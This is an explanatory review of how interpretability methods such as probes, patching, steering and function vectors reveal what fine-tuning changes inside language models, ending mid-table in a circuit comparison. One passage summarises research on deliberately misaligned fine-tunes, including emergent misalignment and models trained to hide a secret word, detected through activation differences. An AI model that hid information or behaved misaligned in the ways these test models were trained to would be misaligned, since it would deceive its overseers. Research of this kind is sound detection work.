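# Do Fine-Tuned Language Models Form Coherent Internal Representations of the Tasks They Learn?

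## The claim, its parts and the methods that test it

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has learned from a very large body of text and trains it a little more on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to make a version that writes legal summaries, keeps to a house style or, in safety research, misbehaves in some chosen way. *Base model* here means the model as it was before the fine-tuning under study, even if it was already a chat model. A *fine-tune* is a copy of the base model after the extra training.

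Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside language models and try to work out how those numbers produce the models' behaviour. Some of their findings on fine-tuned models have encouraged a larger idea, that behaviours trained separately share an internal structure that the right prompt can activate. This idea combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

### How a transformer computes

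Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part is a set of *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a weight for each earlier token and brings over a weighted mixture of the information stored there. The second part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms the vector at each position separately by applying a matrix, a nonlinear function and another matrix.

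What matters most for interpretability is that the layers add. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the computation of layer ℓ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention heads have made their contribution. This running sum at each token is the *residual stream*. Its value at one layer and one token is an *activation*. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a high score makes that token a likely continuation. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can measure the contribution of a single head, take it out, or put in a vector that no layer produced, and let the remaining layers carry on from the altered total.

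### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights to make the text in the new dataset more probable. Storing the change takes as much space as storing the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a much smaller change in *LoRA*. For each weight matrix W they want to adapt, they freeze W and train two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. A layer that computed Wx for an input x now computes Wx + BAx, which is equivalent to replacing W with W + BA. B starts at zero, so the fine-tune starts out identical to the base model.

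The number r, the *rank*, can be very small. In GPT-3, whose vectors are 12,288 numbers long, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough. At rank one, 24,576 trainable numbers define the change to a matrix of about 151 million. B is then a single column and Ax a single number, so BAx always lies along the same line, and only its size and sign vary with the input. A behaviour learned this way need not be a single direction in the model, because LoRA normally adapts matrices in many layers, and the nonlinear steps after each of them can turn a change along one line into something much more complicated.

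### Directions and cosine similarity

A *direction* is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies, such as how formal the text is. Researchers can measure the property by projecting an activation onto the line, and change it by moving the activation along the line. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that models represent concepts in this way. Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation in some settings, with well-documented counterexamples in others.

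Researchers compare two directions by *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the base model's activation on some text was (1, 1). Three fine-tuned models give (4, 5), (5, 4) and (−3, 4) on the same text at the same layer. Subtracting the base model's activation leaves the *activation differences* (3, 4), (4, 3) and (−4, 3), each of length 5. The cosine similarity between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, so the first two fine-tunes moved the activation in almost the same direction. Between (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is (−12 + 12)/25 = 0, so the first and third moved it in perpendicular directions. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so doubling a vector leaves it unchanged.

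Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which changes how to interpret a cosine. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine usually within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though 91 per cent of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector. But chance may be too low a baseline, because real activations are concentrated in some directions more than others. The cosine between unrelated fine-tunes is a better baseline.

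The comparison also requires the models to share a coordinate system. The architecture does not favor particular axes of the residual stream, so two models trained from scratch could hold the same information in rotated form, and the cosine similarity between their directions would mean little. Fine-tunes of one base model inherit its coordinates, but their cosine similarities still call for some caution because further training can rotate a direction.

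### Four claims in one

The idea that fine-tuned behaviours share a structure comes apart into four claims, each stronger than the one before.

1. Training a behaviour into a model leaves an internal trace that researchers can identify.
2. The trace is compact (a single direction, say, or a handful of attention heads) and it causes the behaviour.
3. Behaviours that were trained separately have part of this trace in common.
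4. A prompt can set off the common part, and the behaviours come with it.

There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tunes of seven base models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game. Another six had trained on harmful advice in one field and showed *emergent misalignment*, harmful behaviour well outside that field. The last had trained only on number sequences and developed a preference for cats. For each fine-tune, the researchers ran it and its base model on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text, then averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. When they scaled up this average and added it to the fine-tune's activations,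 the model produced text that resembled its training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with the preference for cats mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and the specific details over 30 times better.

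In the same paper, every training sample touched on the same narrow theme, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted by learning a constant push towards it. Removing the push made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended behaviour less well. The readable trace may therefore reflect the uniformity of the dataset more than how the model produces the behaviour. The trace is also unlikely to be something that a prompt triggers, since it is already present when the model reads the opening words of any web page.

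The requirement that a trace be *compact* is in tension with the requirement that it *cause* the behaviour. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that the parts of a network researchers isolate as responsible for a behaviour are rarely few, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a feature on a six-level scale. At the lowest level, the activations carry some statistical information about the feature. Further up, a specified kind of decoder can read it accurately. Near the top, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the highest level the explanation predicts results it was not fitted to. Showing that a trace can be read from the activations places the claim in the lower half of the scale.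 However, the scale covers one feature in one network and has no level for features that two behaviours share.

The claim about prompts requires that a prompt act through the shared part. Changes in behaviour alone can't establish this, because a prompt that mentions both kittens and share prices might bring out one model's love of cats and another's reckless investment advice by unrelated routes. Something like what the claim describes happens with tasks that a model picks up from its prompt. Researchers can take an activation vector, called a *function vector*, from prompts that specify a task, and adding it elsewhere makes the model do the task. This doesn't show whether behaviours that fine-tuning stores in the weights work in a similar way.

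### Two meanings of "separately trained"

A developer can train behaviours separately by making several copies of one base model and fine-tuning each on its own dataset. LoRA makes this easier because the adapted versions can share one frozen base. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 need about 354 gigabytes when stored this way, compared with about 35 terabytes as full models. Switching between versions means subtracting one update, BA, and adding another, B′A′. A developer can also train several behaviours into the same weights, in one run or one after another, to produce a single model that has them all.

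The claim about prompts has two readings. If separate copies of a model each learn one behaviour, it means that the same prompt brings out each copy's own behaviour. If a single model learns all the behaviours, it means that one prompt brings out several of them. Most studies test only one of these arrangements, and their results do not necessarily hold for the other. Two copies can use the same direction for different behaviours without interference, because each network has only one of them to represent. A single model that learns both has to distinguish them, and may therefore represent them further apart. Training a single model can also have the opposite effect, linking behaviours that would have had nothing in common in separate copies, for instance because all the examples came in the same format.

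### What each method can show

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations carry the property, but the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed them for the tense of the main verb. For comparison, they trained the same networks on data in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. In one of the networks, probes recovered tense with 82.9 per cent accuracy after the ordinary training and 82.8 per cent after the past-tense training, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

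Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors with which the networks started. When the same kind of network started with random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. These were small, pre-transformer networks, but the problem is greater for fine-tunes, whose base model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. A property that a probe finds in the fine-tune may already have been present in the base model, so researchers need to run the same probe on both.

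A failed probe also does not show that a property is absent. Shi and colleagues give an example in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two features that are each either 0 or 1, and rarely 1. If h is 1, the first feature is on, and if h is −1, the second is. The code fails only when both are on. A simple nonlinear rule can therefore read both features almost perfectly if they are rare enough, but the best linear probe never explains more than half the variance of either.

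Probes look for a property that researchers have named in advance. When no property has been named, researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches a recognisable concept. They can apply it to a base model and its fine-tuned version to find candidates for what the training added or strengthened. These candidates are uncertain, partly because the method can report an old feature as new if fine-tuning has only rotated it. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had hardly moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

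To show that a structure affects behaviour, researchers have to interfere with it. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction and checks whether the behaviour survives. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned model's activation is (4, 5) and its difference from the base model is (3, 4). The activation's projection onto (3, 4) is 1.28 times that vector, and removing it leaves (0.16, −0.12). Training contributed only 1.00 of the 1.28, so the ablation also removes the 0.28 that was already in the base model's activation of (1, 1). If the behaviour then disappears, the cause may be damage to something that the base model needed anyway. Careful researchers therefore ablate the same direction in the base model and check that unrelated abilities remain intact.

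Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which stay idle until another head fails and then take over its function. In one study the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution, so the ablation showed only the remaining 30 per cent.

*Patching* is more precise than deletion because it swaps in a specific alternative. In their example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter records the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", copies a few chosen ones into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer shifts towards "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so any shift must come from the difference between the landmarks. To apply the method to fine-tuning, the experimenter runs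 the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and patches activations between them. If activations from the fine-tuned model make the base model show the behaviour, they are sufficient to produce it there. If activations from the base model stop the fine-tuned model from showing it, the activations they replaced were necessary.

These two tests can give conflicting results. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, while breaking either one destroys the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one recovers the behaviour, while breaking one leaves it intact. An activation late in the network already contains the effects of everything before it, so a successful patch of the whole residual stream at a late layer is weak evidence of where training made its change. The result also holds only for the kinds of prompt that the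 researchers tried.

*Steering* adds a vector, multiplied by some strength, to the model's activations as it runs. A change in behaviour is causal evidence about the vector's direction, but weaker evidence about how the model normally works, because a strong enough vector may produce the same behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. The study of narrow fine-tunes used the highest strength at which the text stayed coherent, which may be well beyond any change the training itself caused.

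### Four kinds of sharing

Two behaviours can have something in common in at least four senses, and establishing one does not by itself establish the others.

Two behaviours may share a *location*, if both depend on the same layer or the same attention heads. This is the easiest kind of sharing to find and the least informative, since a single head can serve many purposes. If removing a head impairs both behaviours, it may also impair nearly everything else the model does.

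Two representations may share a *direction*, which a high cosine similarity would indicate. Some overlap is unavoidable in a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. Three directions spread evenly in a plane, for instance, have a cosine of −0.5 with each other. But in a layer thousands of dimensions wide, crowding forces only slight overlaps, so a large cosine needs another explanation. Even when the cosine is large, the small part in which two vectors differ may be the part that matters. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they push the model in opposite directions if the later layers respond mainly to the second number.

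Two behaviours have *interchangeable effects* if the vector for one can produce the same effect as the vector for the other. Adding the vector from a cat-loving fine-tune to a model trained on risky investment advice might make that model talk about cats. This would show that the vector works in a second model, but not whether the two behaviours share anything. To show interchangeable effects, adding the cat vector would have to bring out the risky advice, or removing it would have to suppress that advice. Vectors with a cosine similarity near zero could still pass this test if later layers convert both into the same result.

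Finally, two behaviours may share a *trigger*, meaning that the same word, phrase or context sets off both. One word can start two unrelated processes, and two behaviours that depend on the same direction can have different triggers if different heads write to it. A convincing case for the full claim would therefore have to show that the prompt moves the activations along the shared direction, that both behaviours then appear, and that both disappear when a researcher removes the direction without changing the prompt.

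## How a prompt sets up a task inside a model

Given the text "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a language model will usually continue with "light". It infers from the examples that the task is to give opposites, an ability that researchers call *in-context learning*. Its weights do not change while it reads, so its activations must carry some record of the task by the time it answers. This is the best-understood case of a prompt activating a behaviour, and it needs no fine-tuning.

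### Extracting a function vector

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a way to isolate that record. As a crude first test, they ran GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on many prompts containing examples of opposites. They averaged its activations at the last token after layer 12, then added the average to the activations for a single word given without examples. GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3 per cent of the time. The average evidently contained information about the task, along with much else.

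They searched for the useful part among the attention heads, because these move information from the examples to the last token. GPT-J has 448 heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers. The procedure has four steps.

1. For a task t, collect prompts that contain several worked examples and a final query, and keep the ones the model answers correctly. Average each head's output at the last token over these prompts. For head j in layer ℓ, call the average ā_ℓj(t).
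2. Make a second set of prompts by shuffling the examples' answers, so that "hot" might be paired with "night". The model can no longer reliably infer the task, and the probability of the right answer drops.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the gain in the probability of the correct answer:

   effect = P(correct | shuffled prompt, head output set to ā_ℓj(t)) − P(correct | shuffled prompt)

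   Do this for every head, and average each head's effect over prompts and over all the tasks.
4. Take the heads with the largest average effects (ten of the 448 in GPT-J) and add up their outputs for the task:

   v_t = Σ ā_ℓj(t), summed over the chosen heads

The result, v_t, is the function vector for task t. To test it, Todd and colleagues add it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Because the stream is a sum, this roughly imitates what the ten heads would have added there if the prompt had contained examples of the task.

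They collected more than 40 tasks and concentrated on six: giving opposites, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating English into French, putting a verb in the past tense and making a noun plural. The table gives average accuracy on these six. It counts only queries that the model answers correctly when it is given ten genuine examples, so 100 per cent would mean that the vector fully replaced the examples.

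| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no intervention | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average of the whole activation added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no intervention | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The right-hand column is the harder test because a bare query gives no information about the task, whereas shuffled examples still show what kind of answer to give, such as a capital city. On 34 further tasks, with prompts that contained no examples, the function vectors reached 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 per cent in Llama 2.

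The vectors also work in text unlike the prompts they came from. When GPT-J continued sentences of the form "The word 'x' means", it gave the opposite of x 1.5 per cent of the time without the opposites vector and 55.2 per cent of the time with it. With the English–French vector added, it sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence, although the examples in the prompts contained only single words.

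Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as a trigger for a procedure that the model already has. Part of their evidence is that the vector loses most of its effect when it is added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it carry out the procedure. They also tested whether the vector simply makes certain words more likely. Multiplying it by the model's final matrix shows which words it would promote. For capitals these include "Moscow" and "Paris", and for opposites "counterpart" and "negate". The researchers then built a different vector that promotes the same top 100 words in the same proportions. On opposites, it worked 4.8 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original.

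Some of the vectors can be combined by arithmetic. If the prompt is a list of countries, adding the vector for "copy the last item" to the vector for "give the capital of the first item", then subtracting the vector for "copy the first item", should produce a vector for "give the capital of the last item". In GPT-J this composed vector succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the function vector extracted from examples of the combined task and 32 per cent for ten examples in the prompt. But the same method succeeded only 6 per cent of the time on "translate the last item into French", compared with 45 per cent for examples in the prompt.

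Because step 3 averages over all the tasks, the method picks heads that are useful for many of them. The same ten heads write a different vector for each task. The tasks therefore use the same location in the model, but not necessarily the same direction or the same trigger.

### A simpler vector with a similar effect

At about the same time, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) used the model's whole activation at the last token instead of a sum of selected heads' outputs. "Task vector" already meant the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, so *in-context task vector* is a clearer name for this activation.

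Hendel and colleagues end the example prompt with a dummy query, such as "Plum →", because an activation taken after a real query might contain the answer to that query as well as the task. They record the activation at the arrow in one middle layer. They then run the model on a new query and an arrow, with no examples, and replace the arrow's activation at the same layer with the recorded one. They tested this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, in seven models of between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. The models kept 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor the recorded activation, accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent.

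This looks much better than the 9.5 per cent that Todd and colleagues got from adding an average activation. However, Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation instead of adding to it, searched for the best layer, and used different tasks. Any of these differences could account for the gap.

In a further experiment, the prompt contained examples of one task and the researchers inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for capitalising, the model capitalised 77 per cent of the time. When the examples put verbs in the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. Inserting the vector favours its task, because it replaces the activation at that token and so deletes whatever the model had inferred there from the examples. But the later layers could still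 have used the examples, and mostly they didn't.

Hendel and colleagues also tested how stable the vectors were by making 50 for each task in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model, changing the examples and the dummy query each time. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, and vectors for similar tasks lay near each other. But all of these prompts had the same form, so this doesn't show that the model would represent a task the same way if a user described it instead.

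### Instructions and examples

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared specifying a task by examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", with specifying it by instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city: Egypt". Both prompts should lead to "Cairo". Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from instructions as well as from examples, on about 50 of the datasets that Todd and colleagues used.

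Instructions have no answers to shuffle, so the researchers replaced each instruction with irrelevant text of similar length and probability, or with an instruction for another task, and then scored the heads as before. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples or instructions from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

The heads behind these vectors were mostly different from the heads that carry the task when it comes from examples. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had seven in common in the three-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the eight-billion-parameter ones. Even four is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. The instruction heads also had lower scores, which suggests that interpreting an instruction is spread over more heads.

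Davidson and colleagues next built one vector from the instruction heads' outputs on example prompts and another from the example heads' outputs on instructions. Both worked less well than vectors built from each set of heads on its own type of prompt, but performance usually dropped less for the instruction heads. The researchers conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor role when the task comes from examples, while the main example heads are less useful for instructions.

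Adding the instruction vector and the example vector together usually worked better than adding either alone, as one would expect if they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from making a larger change to the model's activations rather than from combining different information.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found heads that instructions and examples do share. They converted each head's output into words and looked for heads whose words describe the task. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one head in layer 16 promotes words like "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. A head counted as a *lexical task head* for one kind of prompt if, on at least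 10 per cent of the prompts, one of its top ten words was on a list of terms for the task. Across 17 tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads.

To test whether the heads matter, they recorded the heads' average outputs on full prompts and patched them into prompts with only a query, such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering 10 to 90 per cent of performance depending on the task. Outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency of Japan, did not have this effect, even though that task uses some of the same heads. The researchers had to scale up the outputs, so the test shows what the heads can do when amplified.

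How strongly a prompt activates the heads also seems to matter in ordinary use. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and more strongly, than prompts that failed. Amplifying the heads repaired some of the failures. One failed prompt contained "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea", then asked about the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The prompt was ambiguous because North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country. On ambiguous prompts like this one, the heads for the intended task activated more weakly and the heads for naming a country activated more strongly.

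### Whether these findings conflict

One study finds that instructions and examples use different heads, and the other finds that they use the same ones. These findings seem to conflict, but the two studies probably picked out different heads. Both examined the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. Yang and colleagues extracted function vector heads with the standard method and found that they were largely separate from the lexical task heads. A model can have one set of heads whose output names the task whatever the form of the prompt, and another set that depends on the form.

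The two studies also selected heads differently. Davidson and colleagues kept the heads with the largest effect on the answer, averaged over many tasks, whether or not their output was interpretable. Yang and colleagues kept heads that promote recognisable words for the task, so their method misses any head that encodes the task in another way. Under either kind of prompt, a head qualifies only if it promotes words from the same list, which makes some similarity between the outputs likely from the start. However, the rule does not require the same heads to qualify under both kinds of prompt, so the 73 per cent overlap is a real finding.

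Different methods can select different attention heads even when the prompts are of one kind. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-J by how far their output on a task departs from their usual output on ordinary text. On one task, this ranking and the method of Todd and colleagues agreed on only two heads out of ten. Summing the outputs of the heads chosen by the new ranking gave a vector that scored 0.40, against 0.27 for the original method. If two reasonable methods can disagree this much about identical prompts, a small overlap between the heads found for instructions and those found for examples does not prove that the model handles them by separate mechanisms.

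Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out a common representation that their method fails to detect. They have good evidence that the strongest causal heads differ between instructions and examples, while Yang and colleagues have good evidence that some weaker or more specialised heads don't differ. A prompt therefore appears to set up a task in several places at once, and only part of this setup is independent of the user's phrasing.

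### Where a single vector falls short

Most of the tasks described so far have one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) assembled a more varied set of 3,096 tasks, using other language models to generate the examples and grade the answers. In Llama-3-8B, an in-context task vector was enough to make the model translate a sentence into French or rewrite one as a command. It failed to make the model sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type or label the parts of speech in a sentence, although the model could do both when given examples.

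They suspected that such tasks consist of several subtasks, each with its own vector. They tested this by having the language model turn car advertisements into records with a colour, a city and a car model. Inserting a single vector just before the answer barely changed the probability of each correct piece of the record. Inserting a separate vector just before each piece raised the average probabilities to between 0.42 and 0.93. This is a single, highly regular task, but it shows that one prompt can set up a sequence of vectors, each of which the model uses only briefly.

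Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, examined the timing more closely in Google's Gemma 3 models. They took activations from various punctuation and formatting tokens in the prompt and tried to transfer the task with each. With few exceptions, only activations from the colon immediately before an answer worked. Yet once the model had read one full example, a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly any of these tokens. As with the verb-tense probes of Ravichander and colleagues, information that a probe can detect does not necessarily cause the model's behaviour.

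The vectors could hardly transfer some tasks at all. The models got substantially better at counting the colours or fruits among three words when they saw more examples, but vectors taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of the resulting accuracy. When a prompt called for several different tasks in a row, the vector from the colon supported only the first task, and vectors for the later ones formed at the commas between answers. The vector for giving opposites also changed somewhat when that task was the first of several, so the same task can have slightly different representations in different settings.

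Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of why a single vector has limits. They propose that an in-context task vector acts like one extra example, blended from the examples in the prompt. Put the prompt's inputs in the columns of a matrix X and its outputs in the columns of Y, and let β be a list of blending weights. The vector then carries the blended input Xβ and the blended output Yβ. In a simplified transformer whose attention is linear, learning from this one example amounts to estimating the rule as

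W′ ∝ (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

For a new input x, the prediction is Yβ multiplied by the single number (Xβ)·x. This rule has rank one, so it can only produce outputs along one line, as with a rank-one LoRA update. It can't even swap (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the two outputs point in different directions.

Dong and colleagues built one-to-one mapping tasks that no rank-one rule can solve, and confirmed that in-context task vectors fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that also contained examples consistently improved results. Their proof covers only linear attention, so it supports the general idea better than it supports any exact limit in a full model.

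Their account also differs from that of Todd and colleagues in a way that matters for fine-tuning. If the vector refers to a procedure, it can trigger anything the model has learned, however complicated, and might do the same for a procedure learned through fine-tuning. If it is a condensed example, it can convey only what one example could. Their failed tasks favour the condensed-example account, while the success of the opposites vector in ordinary sentences fits the reference account more naturally. Each account may be right about different tasks.

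### What fine-tuning does to these vectors

Developers usually train a language model first on raw text and then, in a stage known as *post-training*, to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Davidson and colleagues tracked how this affected function vectors in OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Function vectors from examples worked in all versions, including the base model. Vectors from instructions were weak in the base model but improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample answers, and again after preference training, which teaches it to favour one answer over another. A final stage of reinforcement learning added little.

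In the Llama models, post-training hardly affected the example heads. The number of heads that instructions and examples shared stayed the same, and their outputs became no more alike. The heads specific to instructions were several layers deeper on average than the example heads in the base models, but at almost the same depth after post-training. Davidson and colleagues take this to mean that post-training adds a way of inferring the task alongside the one that already works for examples.

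They then added instruction vectors from post-trained models to the corresponding base models. Accuracy rose substantially in three of the base models, nearly to the level the vectors produced in the post-trained models. The base models evidently could already do the tasks once they had the vector, which suggests that post-training had mainly taught them to produce it from an instruction. The vectors had little effect on the Llama 3.2 models, however, and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy. Each base model received vectors only from its own post-trained version, so the experiment did not test transfer between two fine-tunes with different training data.

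A behaviour may also disappear because the prompt no longer activates it, although the model still contains it. Training a model on one task after another often makes it worse at the earlier ones, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Gangwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Instruction Tuning*, linked this loss to shifts in the models' function vectors. They concluded that later training mostly changes which functions a model activates rather than overwriting the functions themselves. Models forgot less when trained with a penalty that kept their function vectors stable.

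Prompting for a task and fine-tuning on it can also produce different structures inside a model. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra, et al., 2024) compared how models' activations cluster under the two methods on the same question-answering task. In the first half of the layers, prompting with examples grouped the questions by subject, with related subjects near each other, while fine-tuning produced fuzzier clusters that mixed subjects. Both arrangements changed sharply around the middle of the network. In the second half, the fine-tuned models' clusters corresponded more clearly to the answers, while the prompted models' clusters were less distinct.

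Clusters show how activations are arranged but not which ones cause the answer. The fine-tuned models could still have relied on something like a function vector, and some narrowly fine-tuned models do depend on a single added vector.

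## How fine-tuning changes the circuits a model already has

An added vector can produce a behaviour only if the later layers respond to it in the right way. Training may have built that response, or the base model may already have had it. To find out, researchers compare *circuits*, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task, before and after fine-tuning. The first detailed comparisons, from 2023 and early 2024, found strong evidence that fine-tuned models reuse the base model's circuits. Later work looked at tasks that the base model does badly and found more change.

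### A wrapper around an old ability

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used small transformers and artificial tasks so that they knew what each model could do before fine-tuning. In their main task, a model reads a string of letters generated by a formal grammar and counts how often one letter occurs. Pretraining taught it to count several letters, mostly "a". Fine-tuning then trained it to count only b's. The researchers varied the share of counting examples in pretraining that used "b", from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

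Jain and colleagues also planted a shortcut by making "b" occur exactly once more than "a" in some or all of the fine-tuning strings. On those strings, a model that could already compute f(x), the number of a's in string x, needed to learn only g(n) = n + 1 to get the right answer, g(f(x)). They call a small addition like g a *wrapper*.

Models with almost no earlier training on "b" learned the shortcut, so after fine-tuning they counted b's correctly only in strings where it held. Models with more earlier training learned to count b's properly, as long as the shortcut failed on some of the fine-tuning strings.

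To find the wrapper, the researchers looked for neurons (single units inside an MLP) whose deletion would restore the ability to count a's. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, meaning small adjustments at each step, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough. The recovery alone is not very surprising, because the search was for neurons with this effect. Accuracy on the new task also fell, which is more telling because that should happen if those neurons were adding the one.

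Linear probes could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' activations in most settings, though this doesn't show that the models still used that number.

The last test was to train the models on the old task again. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, models with plenty of early practice on "b" recovered the ability to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice, where the wrapper should be clearest, took about 3,000. A comparison model that had only learned to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. So the old ability survived in the wrapped models, but retraining them was not dramatically faster than teaching the comparison model.

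Jain and colleagues repeated the exercise with small models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. A control model whose pretraining contained no twists wrote them in 12 per cent of its stories before this retraining, 31 per cent after 30 steps and 44 per cent after 300. Two fine-tuned models that also started at 12 per cent reached 44 and 56 per cent after 30 steps, and 81 and 69 per cent after 300. The other four fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31 to 69 per cent of their stories before the retraining, so fine-tuning had not removed much from them.

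The experiments show limits to the wrapper result. Probes recovered less of the old count at the higher learning rate and with little relevant training before fine-tuning. The researchers also wrote a program that counts a's and compiled it into a transformer. After fine-tuning, this model's attention stayed on the letter "a", except when the learning rate was high and the data contained no shortcut. The models in the main experiments already had an almost correct ability, so the results show what fine-tuning tends to do in that situation, but not how often large language models are in it.

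### The same heads before and after

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied the same question in a real language model, Llama-7B. The model had to keep track of which object was in which box. Given "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on for seven boxes, followed by "Box F contains the", it should continue with "apple". They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions, one trained on user conversations and two on arithmetic. None of the three was fine-tuned on the box task, but the arithmetic models did much better at it than Llama-7B.

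Prakash and colleagues used *path patching* to find the circuit in the base model. This method replaces the signal travelling from one component to another instead of a component's whole output. The replacement comes from a prompt with different boxes, objects and question. The score for a path is (p′ − p)/p, where p and p′ are the probabilities of the right answer before and after the replacement, and a strongly negative score marks an important path. They started from the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards, searching at each step for the heads that feed those already found. This gave 90 heads in four groups, which they cut to 72 by dropping any that contributed less than 1 per cent.

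They then tested the 72 heads in all four models, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. Guessing among the seven objects would be correct 14 per cent of the time.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, base model's 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
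| FLoat-7B | same arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

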